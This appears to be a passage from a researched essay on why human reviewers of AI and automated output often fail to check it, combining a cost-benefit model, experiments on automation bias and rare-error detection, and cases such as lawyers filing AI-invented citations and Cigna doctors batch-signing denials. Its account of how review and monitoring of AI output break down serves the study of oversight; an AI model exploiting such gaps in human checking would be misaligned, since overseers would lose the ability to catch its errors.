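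| AI error rate | 10% chance of tracing a missed error | 50% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6 minutes | 48 minutes | 96 minutes |
| 1% | 4.8 minutes | 24 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 0.1% | 29 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

If a check takes five minutes and a missed error has a 10% chance of being traced to the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to check when the AI is wrong 2% of the time. When the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, checking is not worthwhile for the reviewer even if every missed error is traced to them. Accountability raises the chance of tracing an error (*q*) or the reviewer's loss when it is traced (*L*), but the AI's error rate (*e*) falls as the AI improves. If the error rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, an organisation would have to make *q* × *L* twenty times as large to give the reviewer the same reason to check.

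Most reviewers also care about the people their decisions affect. Suppose a reviewer would work another 2,000 minutes to avoid missing an error, whether or not anyone traced it to them. The left-hand side becomes *e* × *d* × (*q* × *L* + 2,000). With an error rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance that a missed error is traced, the longest check worth doing is then about two minutes, still well short of five.

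Some checks take much longer than five minutes. An AI agent carries out tasks in many steps. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a user approving its actions has to judge each decision as an expert would, follow the agent's plan, consult scattered sources and remember what the agent has already done. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support this much mental work.

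### When not checking is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that infrequent checking can be rational, an argument Parasuraman and Manzey discuss in their 2010 review. People who monitor several things should look most often at the ones most likely to need attention. They should seldom look at a system that almost never fails, so they will miss some of its failures even if they divide their attention as well as possible. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To show that people check too little, researchers have to work out how often a good monitor would look and then find that people look less often.

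A decision that is rational for the reviewer may be bad for the organisation. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as losing 20,000 minutes of staff time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the organisation should be willing to spend up to 16 minutes on a check, but the reviewer in the example benefits only if the check takes less than 29 seconds. Accountability is one way to close that gap. But if a missed error does only 2,000 minutes' worth of harm, a check is worth 1.6 minutes to the organisation, and pressing reviewers to spend five minutes on each item would waste their time.

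### The time ceiling

Even reviewers who are motivated to check every item may not have time. Suppose a reviewer receives 400 items a day and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take 2,000 minutes, and an eight-hour day has 480. The reviewer can check at most 96 items, or 24%, even without breaks or other duties.

With an error rate of 2%, about eight of the 400 items are wrong. If the reviewer checks 96 at random and finds 80% of the errors among them, they catch about 1.5 of the eight. Greater accountability can't raise that number, because the reviewer has already spent the whole day checking.

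The reviewer could instead spend 72 seconds on each item. If that is enough to find 19% of errors, the reviewer again catches 1.5 errors. If many errors are obvious at a glance and the reviewer finds 40% of them all, the reviewer catches 3.2, but most errors still get through. Checking every item properly would take more than four full-time reviewers.

When time is short, each check also makes it harder for a reviewer to meet a daily quota, much as checking made it harder for the simulator participants to justify their speed. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola similarly expects time shortages and productivity targets in government offices to turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. The invented workload of 72 seconds per item is not extreme, since some reported review times in insurance are far shorter.

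### Competing tasks

The best-known evidence that workload reduces checking comes from a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which the 2010 review also describes. Participants monitored engine gauges while keeping a cursor on target and managing fuel. An automated system was supposed to detect and fix engine faults but sometimes failed. Participants noticed 33% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between more and less reliable periods. In a further experiment, participants who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied.

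These results fit the model. Participants could easily check the gauges when they had nothing else to do, but with other tasks to perform, checking took attention away from the cursor and the fuel. The changes in reliability probably also reminded them that the system could fail.

People also seem to miss more when they are busier than usual. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 study, participants took over from automation and had to resolve conflicts it had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve them for each unit their workload rose above their own average. Participants with a higher average workload than others did no worse. The link between workload and missed conflicts is a correlation, so harder situations may have both raised the workload and hidden the conflicts.

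*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment that varied time pressure in a simulated screening task. Participants answered correctly 90.4% of the time under low pressure and 83.7% of the time under high pressure. The pressure mainly led them to overlook targets. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a target and by 4.0 points on other bags.

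### Experts under a countdown

The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), who sometimes gave up correct estimates for wrong AI ones, also worked under a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images in each round. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells both unaided and with a working AI system, at least two weeks apart.

The researchers scored how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate on a scale from 0 to 1, as in the house-price experiment. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

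| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Average movement towards the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct estimates given up for wrong ones, of 280 | 19 | 19 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The experts relied on the AI significantly more under the countdown. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but their final estimates in those cases were further from the truth. With only 19 such cases in each condition, that difference may be due to chance. Experts who used the AI under the countdown still made smaller errors on average than experts who worked without the AI or a countdown.

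Heavier reliance under time pressure is therefore sometimes reasonable, since someone with ten seconds and a reasonably accurate adviser should probably rely on the adviser more. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually lack time because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. The experts in their study had only one task and still showed some automation bias, and earlier research they cite suggests that a complicated check may cause it even without competing tasks.

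Some earlier experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied more on a facial recognition system when they were hurried. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell from its initial level by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high, but the differences between these drops were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

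### Less effort when the AI is confident

According to the model, people should put less effort into an item when the AI is more likely to be right. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond to an AI's confidence. They asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw 30 statements, each with GPT-4o's probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of statements with a 70% rating were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a better chance of winning $20 for accurate estimates.

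Reviewers spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement. When the AI rated a statement as certain to be true, they spent about 40% less time on it and used outside sources less than when the AI gave it a 50% probability of being true.

Participants spent less time on statements when the AI was more certain, as the model predicts, but the difference was smaller than predicted. Checking a statement has no value if the AI is justifiably certain, yet participants still spent about 60% as long on these statements as on the most uncertain ones. Some of that time went to reading the statement and entering an answer. Participants also trusted their own conclusions too much. They would have been right more often by following the AI whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

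Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort only slightly reduced the quality of participants' own information. In this task, checking less was a smaller problem than rejecting good advice after checking. The result might differ in work where an AI's high-confidence answers are wrong more often than its stated probabilities imply.

### Rare errors are harder to see

In the model, the chance of finding an error is fixed, but people are more likely to overlook things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

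People may miss an even larger share of targets when targets are rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had little to lose by missing a target, so the figures may not apply to professionals.

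Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these included, about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

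The clinic and the laboratory differed both in how common cancer was and in whether the radiologists knew they were in a study. Knowing this in the laboratory may have made them more careful, although Evans and colleagues think apparently real patients would have motivated them more.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a stricter criterion, needing much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. A reviewer who sees thousands of correct outputs may therefore look directly at a wrong one, doubt it, and still accept it.

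Researchers disagree about what else causes people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) instead found that people often respond too quickly and can correct themselves if given the chance, although later experiments showed that this chance helps little when the search is difficult.

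If checks also find a smaller share of errors (*d*) when errors are rarer, the incentive to check shrinks faster than the table shows. Suppose a check finds 80% of errors when 2% of outputs are wrong but only 50% when 0.1% are. At the 0.1% rate, the longest worthwhile check is then 18 seconds, rather than the 29 seconds it would be if checks still found 80% of errors.

### Being watched while looking for rare targets

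One experiment comes close to testing whether accountability can offset the effect of rarity. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had 100 students look for tools among other objects in a simplified version of baggage screening. Each student did the task once with two cameras filming them and once without. The experimenter told them that a stranger would analyse their behaviour from the video.

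| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed, not filmed | Tools missed, filmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.4% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

Filming reduced misses slightly. The effect was only just statistically significant and did not vary significantly with how rare the tools were. When tools were rarest, filming prevented fewer than three misses per 100 tools, while making tools common would have prevented about 27. Filmed students reported tools more readily but were not significantly better at recognising them.

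The students expected to be watched but not to have to explain themselves, so real accountability might have a larger effect. An earlier paper, *Increasing Visual Search Accuracy by Being Watched* (Miyazaki, 2013), reported an experiment in which people searched more slowly and more accurately when they believed someone was watching.

Rewards also help, but apparently less than frequency does. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but that frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. In the model, doubling either *L* or *e* doubles the value of a check, but in practice people may respond more to how often they find something than to what they gain or lose by it.

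### Re-review and planted errors

An organisation can discover more missed errors by having a second person re-review a random sample of items. If that person re-examines 20% of the items and finds 80% of the errors in them, the chance that someone traces a missed error to the original reviewer rises from 10% to about 24%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the longest check worth the reviewer's time grows from 29 to 70 seconds, but a check takes five minutes. At 2%, the reviewer already had reason to check as many items as time allowed. The re-review therefore changes the reviewer's decision about whether to check only for error rates between roughly 0.4% and 1%. It also takes the second person 400 minutes a day for a workload of 400 items, although they will find some errors too.

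If an organisation plants errors by inserting items it knows are wrong, it can always tell when a reviewer misses one, and the reviewer encounters errors more often. Suppose it adds four planted errors to a day's 400 items when the AI's own error rate is 0.1%, and each one the reviewer misses leads to ten hours of retraining. The longest worthwhile check rises from 29 seconds to 5.2 minutes, just enough to justify the five-minute check.

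Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require, which inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn at once when they have found a fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard need further training. The planted mammograms worked in a similar way, and Evans and colleagues, who suggest using the method for routine audits, had to invent patient names and records and prevent the cases from receiving official reports. A benefits office would need similar safeguards so that no fictitious refusal triggered a real letter or payment.

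Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for the letter T among Ls. One in ten of the real displays contained a T. When the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that required a search and came with feedback, students found more of the real Ts, with no significant increase in false alarms. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

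Later experiments showed that planted targets mainly helped people find similar-looking targets. They seemed to work because they made targets feel more common, not because of the feedback alone. The students did not have to answer for their misses, so planted errors may improve checking even without accountability. But a reviewer who sees only planted arithmetic mistakes may not get better at noticing an invented source, so an organisation would have to base its planted errors on those its system makes and update them when the system changes.

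Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, was larger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. When errors are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors would avoid this repeated confirmation.

Experiencing an aid's failures during training can also increase later checking. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later gathered more of the information they needed to verify its advice. People who checked least were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The experiment was small, but its results are consistent with the Skitka group's finding that merely telling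 people to check did little.

### Choosing what to check

Reviewers can't check everything, so it matters which items they choose. If the organisation can rank the 400 items by risk, and the riskiest 96 contain six of the eight errors, checking those 96 raises the error rate among checked items from 2% to about 6%. In the same 480 minutes, the reviewer now catches 4.8 errors instead of 1.5. The errors may also be easier to notice because they are less rare.

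The fact-checking experiment supports this kind of selection. Agarwal and colleagues used its results to predict how accurate several ways of dividing the work would be, then tested them with new participants.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's probability for every statement | 73.5% |
| AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 75.1% |

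All the predictions tested came within 1.6 percentage points of the new results. The best arrangement automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people. Its advantage over the AI alone was small and may not last. For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement is estimated to send far fewer statements to people and to be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

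Using the AI's confidence to choose which items to review works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could correct GPT-4o's probabilities because they knew which statements were true, but many organisations don't have that information. Confident errors would then escape review, and the organisation might never learn of them. To catch some of these errors, a reviewer could spend most of the day on risky items and the rest on a random sample of the others. If the sample contains more errors than expected, the ranking needs improvement.

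In the example, two errors remain among the 304 items nobody checks. If the organisation still had the reviewer sign for those items, it would hold the reviewer accountable for errors they had no time to find.

### Accountability and workload together

No known experiment has varied both accountability and workload among people who review automated output. The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* varied both its text about responsibility and how much the dashboard condensed the applicants' data. It found no significant interaction between the two, but it gave everyone the same number of applicants.

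The model predicts that accountability will help less as workload grows. With 40 items a day, a reviewer could check them all in 200 minutes and find 80% of the errors. With 400 items, the same reviewer could find at most 19% by checking at random. An experiment that gave people plenty of time could therefore show a large benefit that would mostly disappear in a busy office.

No study appears to have followed the effect of accountability on such reviewers for weeks, either. The forecasting tournament lasted ten months, but the forecasters had no system to review and received regular feedback. Reviewers who go months without finding an error or hearing from an auditor may lower their estimates of both *e* and *q*. Spatola reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If the same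 happens to accountable reviewers, an hour-long experiment will overestimate how much they check after a year in the job.

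## Professionals who already sign for AI-assisted work

In some professions, people sign work that software has done or helped with, and they risk fines or their careers if it is wrong. Unlike most participants in the experiments, they answer to real audiences over many years. But these cases rarely have a comparison group or any record of what the signer did before signing.

### Lawyers and invented citations

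Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people who represent themselves certify, when they file a document in federal court, that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. This applies even if a junior colleague or an AI wrote the draft.

Formally, this is process accountability, because the rule's test is whether the inquiry was reasonable. In practice, judges usually examine the inquiry only after someone notices a bad result, such as a citation to a nonexistent case. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

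Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that discuss such material. He had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Two earlier counts from the database, one in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) and one from the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026), give more detail on the United States.

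| Year | All US decisions (to 27 July 2026) | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral | US decisions involving lawyers (to 12 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | not given | not given | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | not given | not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 | 58 | 21 | 361 |

Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, though these figures include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a harsher case, in which a judge suspended a lawyer from practising in the court's district for three months, removed him and his firm from the case and ordered them to pay more than $47,000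 in fees.

The share of decisions with a monetary sanction fell from 19% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, but judges had not necessarily become more lenient. In many of the 2026 decisions, the judge ordered the filer to explain what happened, and a sanction may still follow.

### Why the count cannot show that sanctions fail

Langham takes the growth as a sign that lawyers "have not heeded the warnings". In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) also treat the growing number of filings as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would make people careful. But their graph shows a cumulative total, which cannot fall however careful lawyers become.

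Even a yearly count depends on much more than lawyers' care. It is roughly

*N* × *h* × *u* × *k*

where *N* is the number of AI-assisted filings, *h* is the share of drafts with an invented citation, *u* is the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and *k* is the chance that a court notices and writes about it. Sanctions are meant to lower *u*. The invented figures below show what can happen when they succeed while AI use grows.

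| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 5% | 5% |
| Of those, not corrected before filing | 10% | 5% |
| Of those, noticed in a court decision | 40% | 40% |
| Decisions in the database | 200 | 400 |

The count of invented citations could double in a year even if filers became twice as good at catching them, if AI use grew fast enough. Measuring their improvement would require knowing how many filings involved AI, and nobody does. The available surveys only suggest that the number is large and growing. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers used AI in legal research. Hicks cites another survey in which the share of law firms' summer associates who used AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year.

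The count may now be falling, which would be just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, which would mean that *h* has fallen, and the decline would not show whether lawyers check more. Liu and colleagues had found no steady improvement in *h*. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks, and the share of invented citations fell from around 25% in early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. But that model dates from late 2025, so *h* could have fallen since.

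The decline may also shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. His worldwide total was 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 quarters from his November 2026 total leaves about 944 decisions through the end of 2025, so he seems to have added some 230 older decisions since then. That is an increase of about a third, larger than the 19% drop from the first quarter of 2026 to the third.

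Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves looks more promising, because both groups sign but only lawyers have a licence to lose. On Langham's figures, lawyers accounted for 40% of US decisions in 2025 and 38% in 2026, so the threat to their licences had no visible effect on their share. As with the other comparisons, though, the two groups may have taken up AI at different speeds. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, classes 18% of his first 100 entries as involving lawyers and 64% as involving people representing themselves. He warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that such figures do not establish comparative error rates.

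The database does at least show that a signature backed by real penalties does not guarantee verification. Hundreds of lawyers have filed invented material despite a personal duty to check it, years after *Mata* made the risk famous. Liu and colleagues report that some told the courts they had not had time to check. In a Delaware case, local counsel took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the brief at the last minute, which would have left him little chance to find them. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

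Courts also consider what lawyers do after someone finds an error. Vaquill AI quotes two appeals courts, one saying it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyers had been more open about their mistakes, and the other saying it might have. This gives lawyers a reason to admit mistakes, but it does little to make them check their work before filing.

Lawyers also have to check more than whether a case exists. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law, which are harder to spot. A lawyer who only looks up each case name in a database would miss them. Texas has proposed that people who sign filings vouch specifically for their citations, quotations and accounts of what courts held, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In the 2000 flight-simulator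 experiment, whether people checked depended on what they had to answer for, so a specific promise might work better than a general one.

If some states adopt such rules before others, researchers could test this by drawing a random sample of filings from each state, before and after the change, and checking every citation. That would give a rate instead of a count, and it would include errors that no judge had noticed. Software could do the first pass, but not the whole check. In an agent that Liu and colleagues built to check citations, GPT-5 found 84% of planted errors, but it scored only 55% on a measure that also penalises false alarms, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. The researchers would also have to find out which filings involved AI, or at least how AI use had changed in each state. Otherwise, a drop in *h* could still be mistaken for better checking.

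### Doctors who sign insurance denials

The insurance company Cigna recorded how long its signers took, which gives a clearer view of what they did. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. It did simple matching rather than modern AI, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade. When a claim did not match, it went to a company doctor to sign the denial.

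Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in two months. Holding that doctor accountable could not have made a proper review of them all possible, because even five minutes per claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, the work of roughly 30 full-time doctors over the same period.

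Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had built PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied payment rather than care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the figures. A former executive disputed this account of the system's purpose, because Cigna had been paying such claims before.

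The doctors' names appeared on letters to patients, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so the doctors were unlikely to have to answer for most decisions. The company also monitored their speed, sending each doctor a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. In the flight simulator, participants who had to justify their speed checked less than those who had to justify nothing.

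ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer then decided that the test was justified. The second doctor had given a reason specific to the patient and was still overruled, so a written justification doesn't prove careful checking either.

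In July 2023, Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. The judge later ruled partly for Cigna but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, according to Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, the parties agreed to drop one of the three remaining named plaintiffs. Twelve days later, in another *Joint Stipulation*, they asked for more time to gather evidence. By then, they had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action, and no trial had been held on what the doctors did.

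Some states have since tried to make the doctor's review more than a formality. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and forbids insurers from leaving a denial to AI. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The batch signing ProPublica described would plainly conflict with that law. But a signed letter doesn't show whether the doctor read the file or opened it for three seconds and agreed with the software.

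There is no good public measure of how accurate the PXDX reviews were. The nearest figures concern other Cigna plans. In a later ProPublica article on a congressional inquiry, a committee chair noted that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Reviewers therefore overturned about 16% of refusals. If those refusals were all wrong, the overall error rate was between 16% and 96%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were also wrong. The rate is probably nearer the lower end, because patients are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but only a review of unappealed refusals could narrow the range. Some appeals may succeed because the patient sends new information, in which case the first reviewer may have made no mistake.

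### Audit partners who sign their own names

Auditing provides a before-and-after comparison of the signature itself, which the evidence on lawyers and doctors does not, although the auditing studies don't involve AI. An audit report on a company's accounts traditionally names the accounting firm but not the partner who led the audit. When regulators began to require the partner's name, they created a natural experiment, a change that researchers could study without having arranged it.

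Britain began requiring audit partners to sign their reports personally for financial years starting from April 2008. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that audit quality improved afterwards. Companies reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than expected for the business, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Abnormal accruals and meeting a threshold can both be signs that managers are manipulating profits. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees rose too, possibly because partners did more work once their names were public, or because they charged more for the risk.

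The British result is hard to interpret because auditors began signing in the middle of the financial crisis. Companies' accounts changed for other reasons in those years, and auditors had cause to be more cautious whether or not they signed.

The United States began requiring audit firms to name the lead partner in 2017. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared changes at affected companies with changes at several groups of companies that the rule should not have affected. They found little evidence that the requirement had improved audit quality or raised audit fees.

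Both results could be right. The American rule puts the partner's name in a separate public form, whereas a British partner signs the report itself, which may feel more personal. American partners also already faced inspections and lawsuits, so publishing their names may have added little, just as an experimenter's announcement may add little for an airline pilot. But the American comparison better separates the rule's effect from other changes at the time, so the British improvement is weak evidence that a signature alone increases scrutiny.

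Both studies also inferred partners' behaviour from companies' accounts. Accruals can improve because the partner checked more carefully, because the audit team did, or because the company's managers became more cautious when they expected the partner to be more cautious. To attribute the change to the partner's checking, researchers would need to know which of the team's working papers the partner opened and what the partner then changed.

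### From approving every prescription to checking a sample

Utah is testing an arrangement in which physicians review an AI's prescriptions less closely as it builds a track record. A state-approved pilot that began in October 2026 lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Under the plan described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for patients 101 to 500, and then checks only a weekly sample.

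Reviewing a sample avoids asking one person to sign for more cases than they can read, which was the central problem at Cigna. A physician with 20 sampled prescriptions a week can review each one properly. But most prescriptions then go out with no individual check, and the sample may catch errors slowly. Suppose the AI issues 400 prescriptions a week and 1% are wrong. A random sample of 20 would contain a wrong one about once every five weeks. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for drugs with serious side effects.

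The decision to loosen oversight depends on the results of the early stages. If the physician approves the first 100 prescriptions without changes, and would have caught any error, the AI's true error rate is probably below 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. But a physician who approved everything without reading would also make no changes, and the pilot would then reduce supervision because of the physician's inattention. Having a second physician choose treatments for some of the same patients, without seeing the AI's choice, would help distinguish an accurate AI from an inattentive physician.

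Comparing the stages could also show whether physicians review a prescription more carefully before it goes out or afterwards, when changing it means contacting the patient. But physicians will be more familiar with the system by the later stage, so a simple comparison would mix the two effects. Keeping a small random sample of later prescriptions under prior approval would make the comparison fairer.

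### Records that separate scrutiny from a signature

A signature shows that someone accepted responsibility. An organisation needs other records to show that they also examined the case, and any one of these can mislead on its own.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. It can show that a reviewer did not scrutinize a case, since nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but it cannot prove that they did. An average can also hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on one case and a second on each of the next 49 averages 13 seconds. Whether the reviewer slows down when the file contains evidence against the recommendation is more informative, because someone reading the file usually would.

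A log of opened files shows whether the reviewer had the contrary evidence on screen before the decision or only after it. That evidence is the patient's record for a denied claim, and the cited judgment itself, not just a search result with the right name, for a legal brief. But reviewers can open a file without taking it in, particularly if they know that someone counts their clicks. The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot may likewise have looked without taking in what they saw.

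An assessment of reviewers has to record both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone. In the hypothetical example below, each reviewer signs 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Reviewer A | 40 | 10 | 980 |
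| Reviewer B | 5 | 45 | 910 |

Reviewers A and B both override 5% of recommendations, so a manager who saw only that figure would think them equally vigilant. Reviewer B may well open every file and spend longer on it than A does, yet the organisation would get better decisions by accepting every recommendation than by relying on B's review. A low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers who agree to avoid blame look the same in the log as those who agree because the system is right.

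Telling these people apart requires knowing which recommendations were right. Someone could re-examine a random sample of cases, including ones nobody complained about, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a sample of 400 contains about 396 right ones, enough to show whether a reviewer wrongly overrides correct recommendations. It contains only about four wrong ones, too few to judge how well that reviewer catches errors. Measuring that would require planting errors or pooling results from many reviewers.

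Court decisions don't show how often lawyers catch false citations, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it before filing never appears in Charlotin's database. Law firms could keep the AI's drafts and compare them with the versions they filed to see how many false citations the lawyers removed, and how many sound ones.
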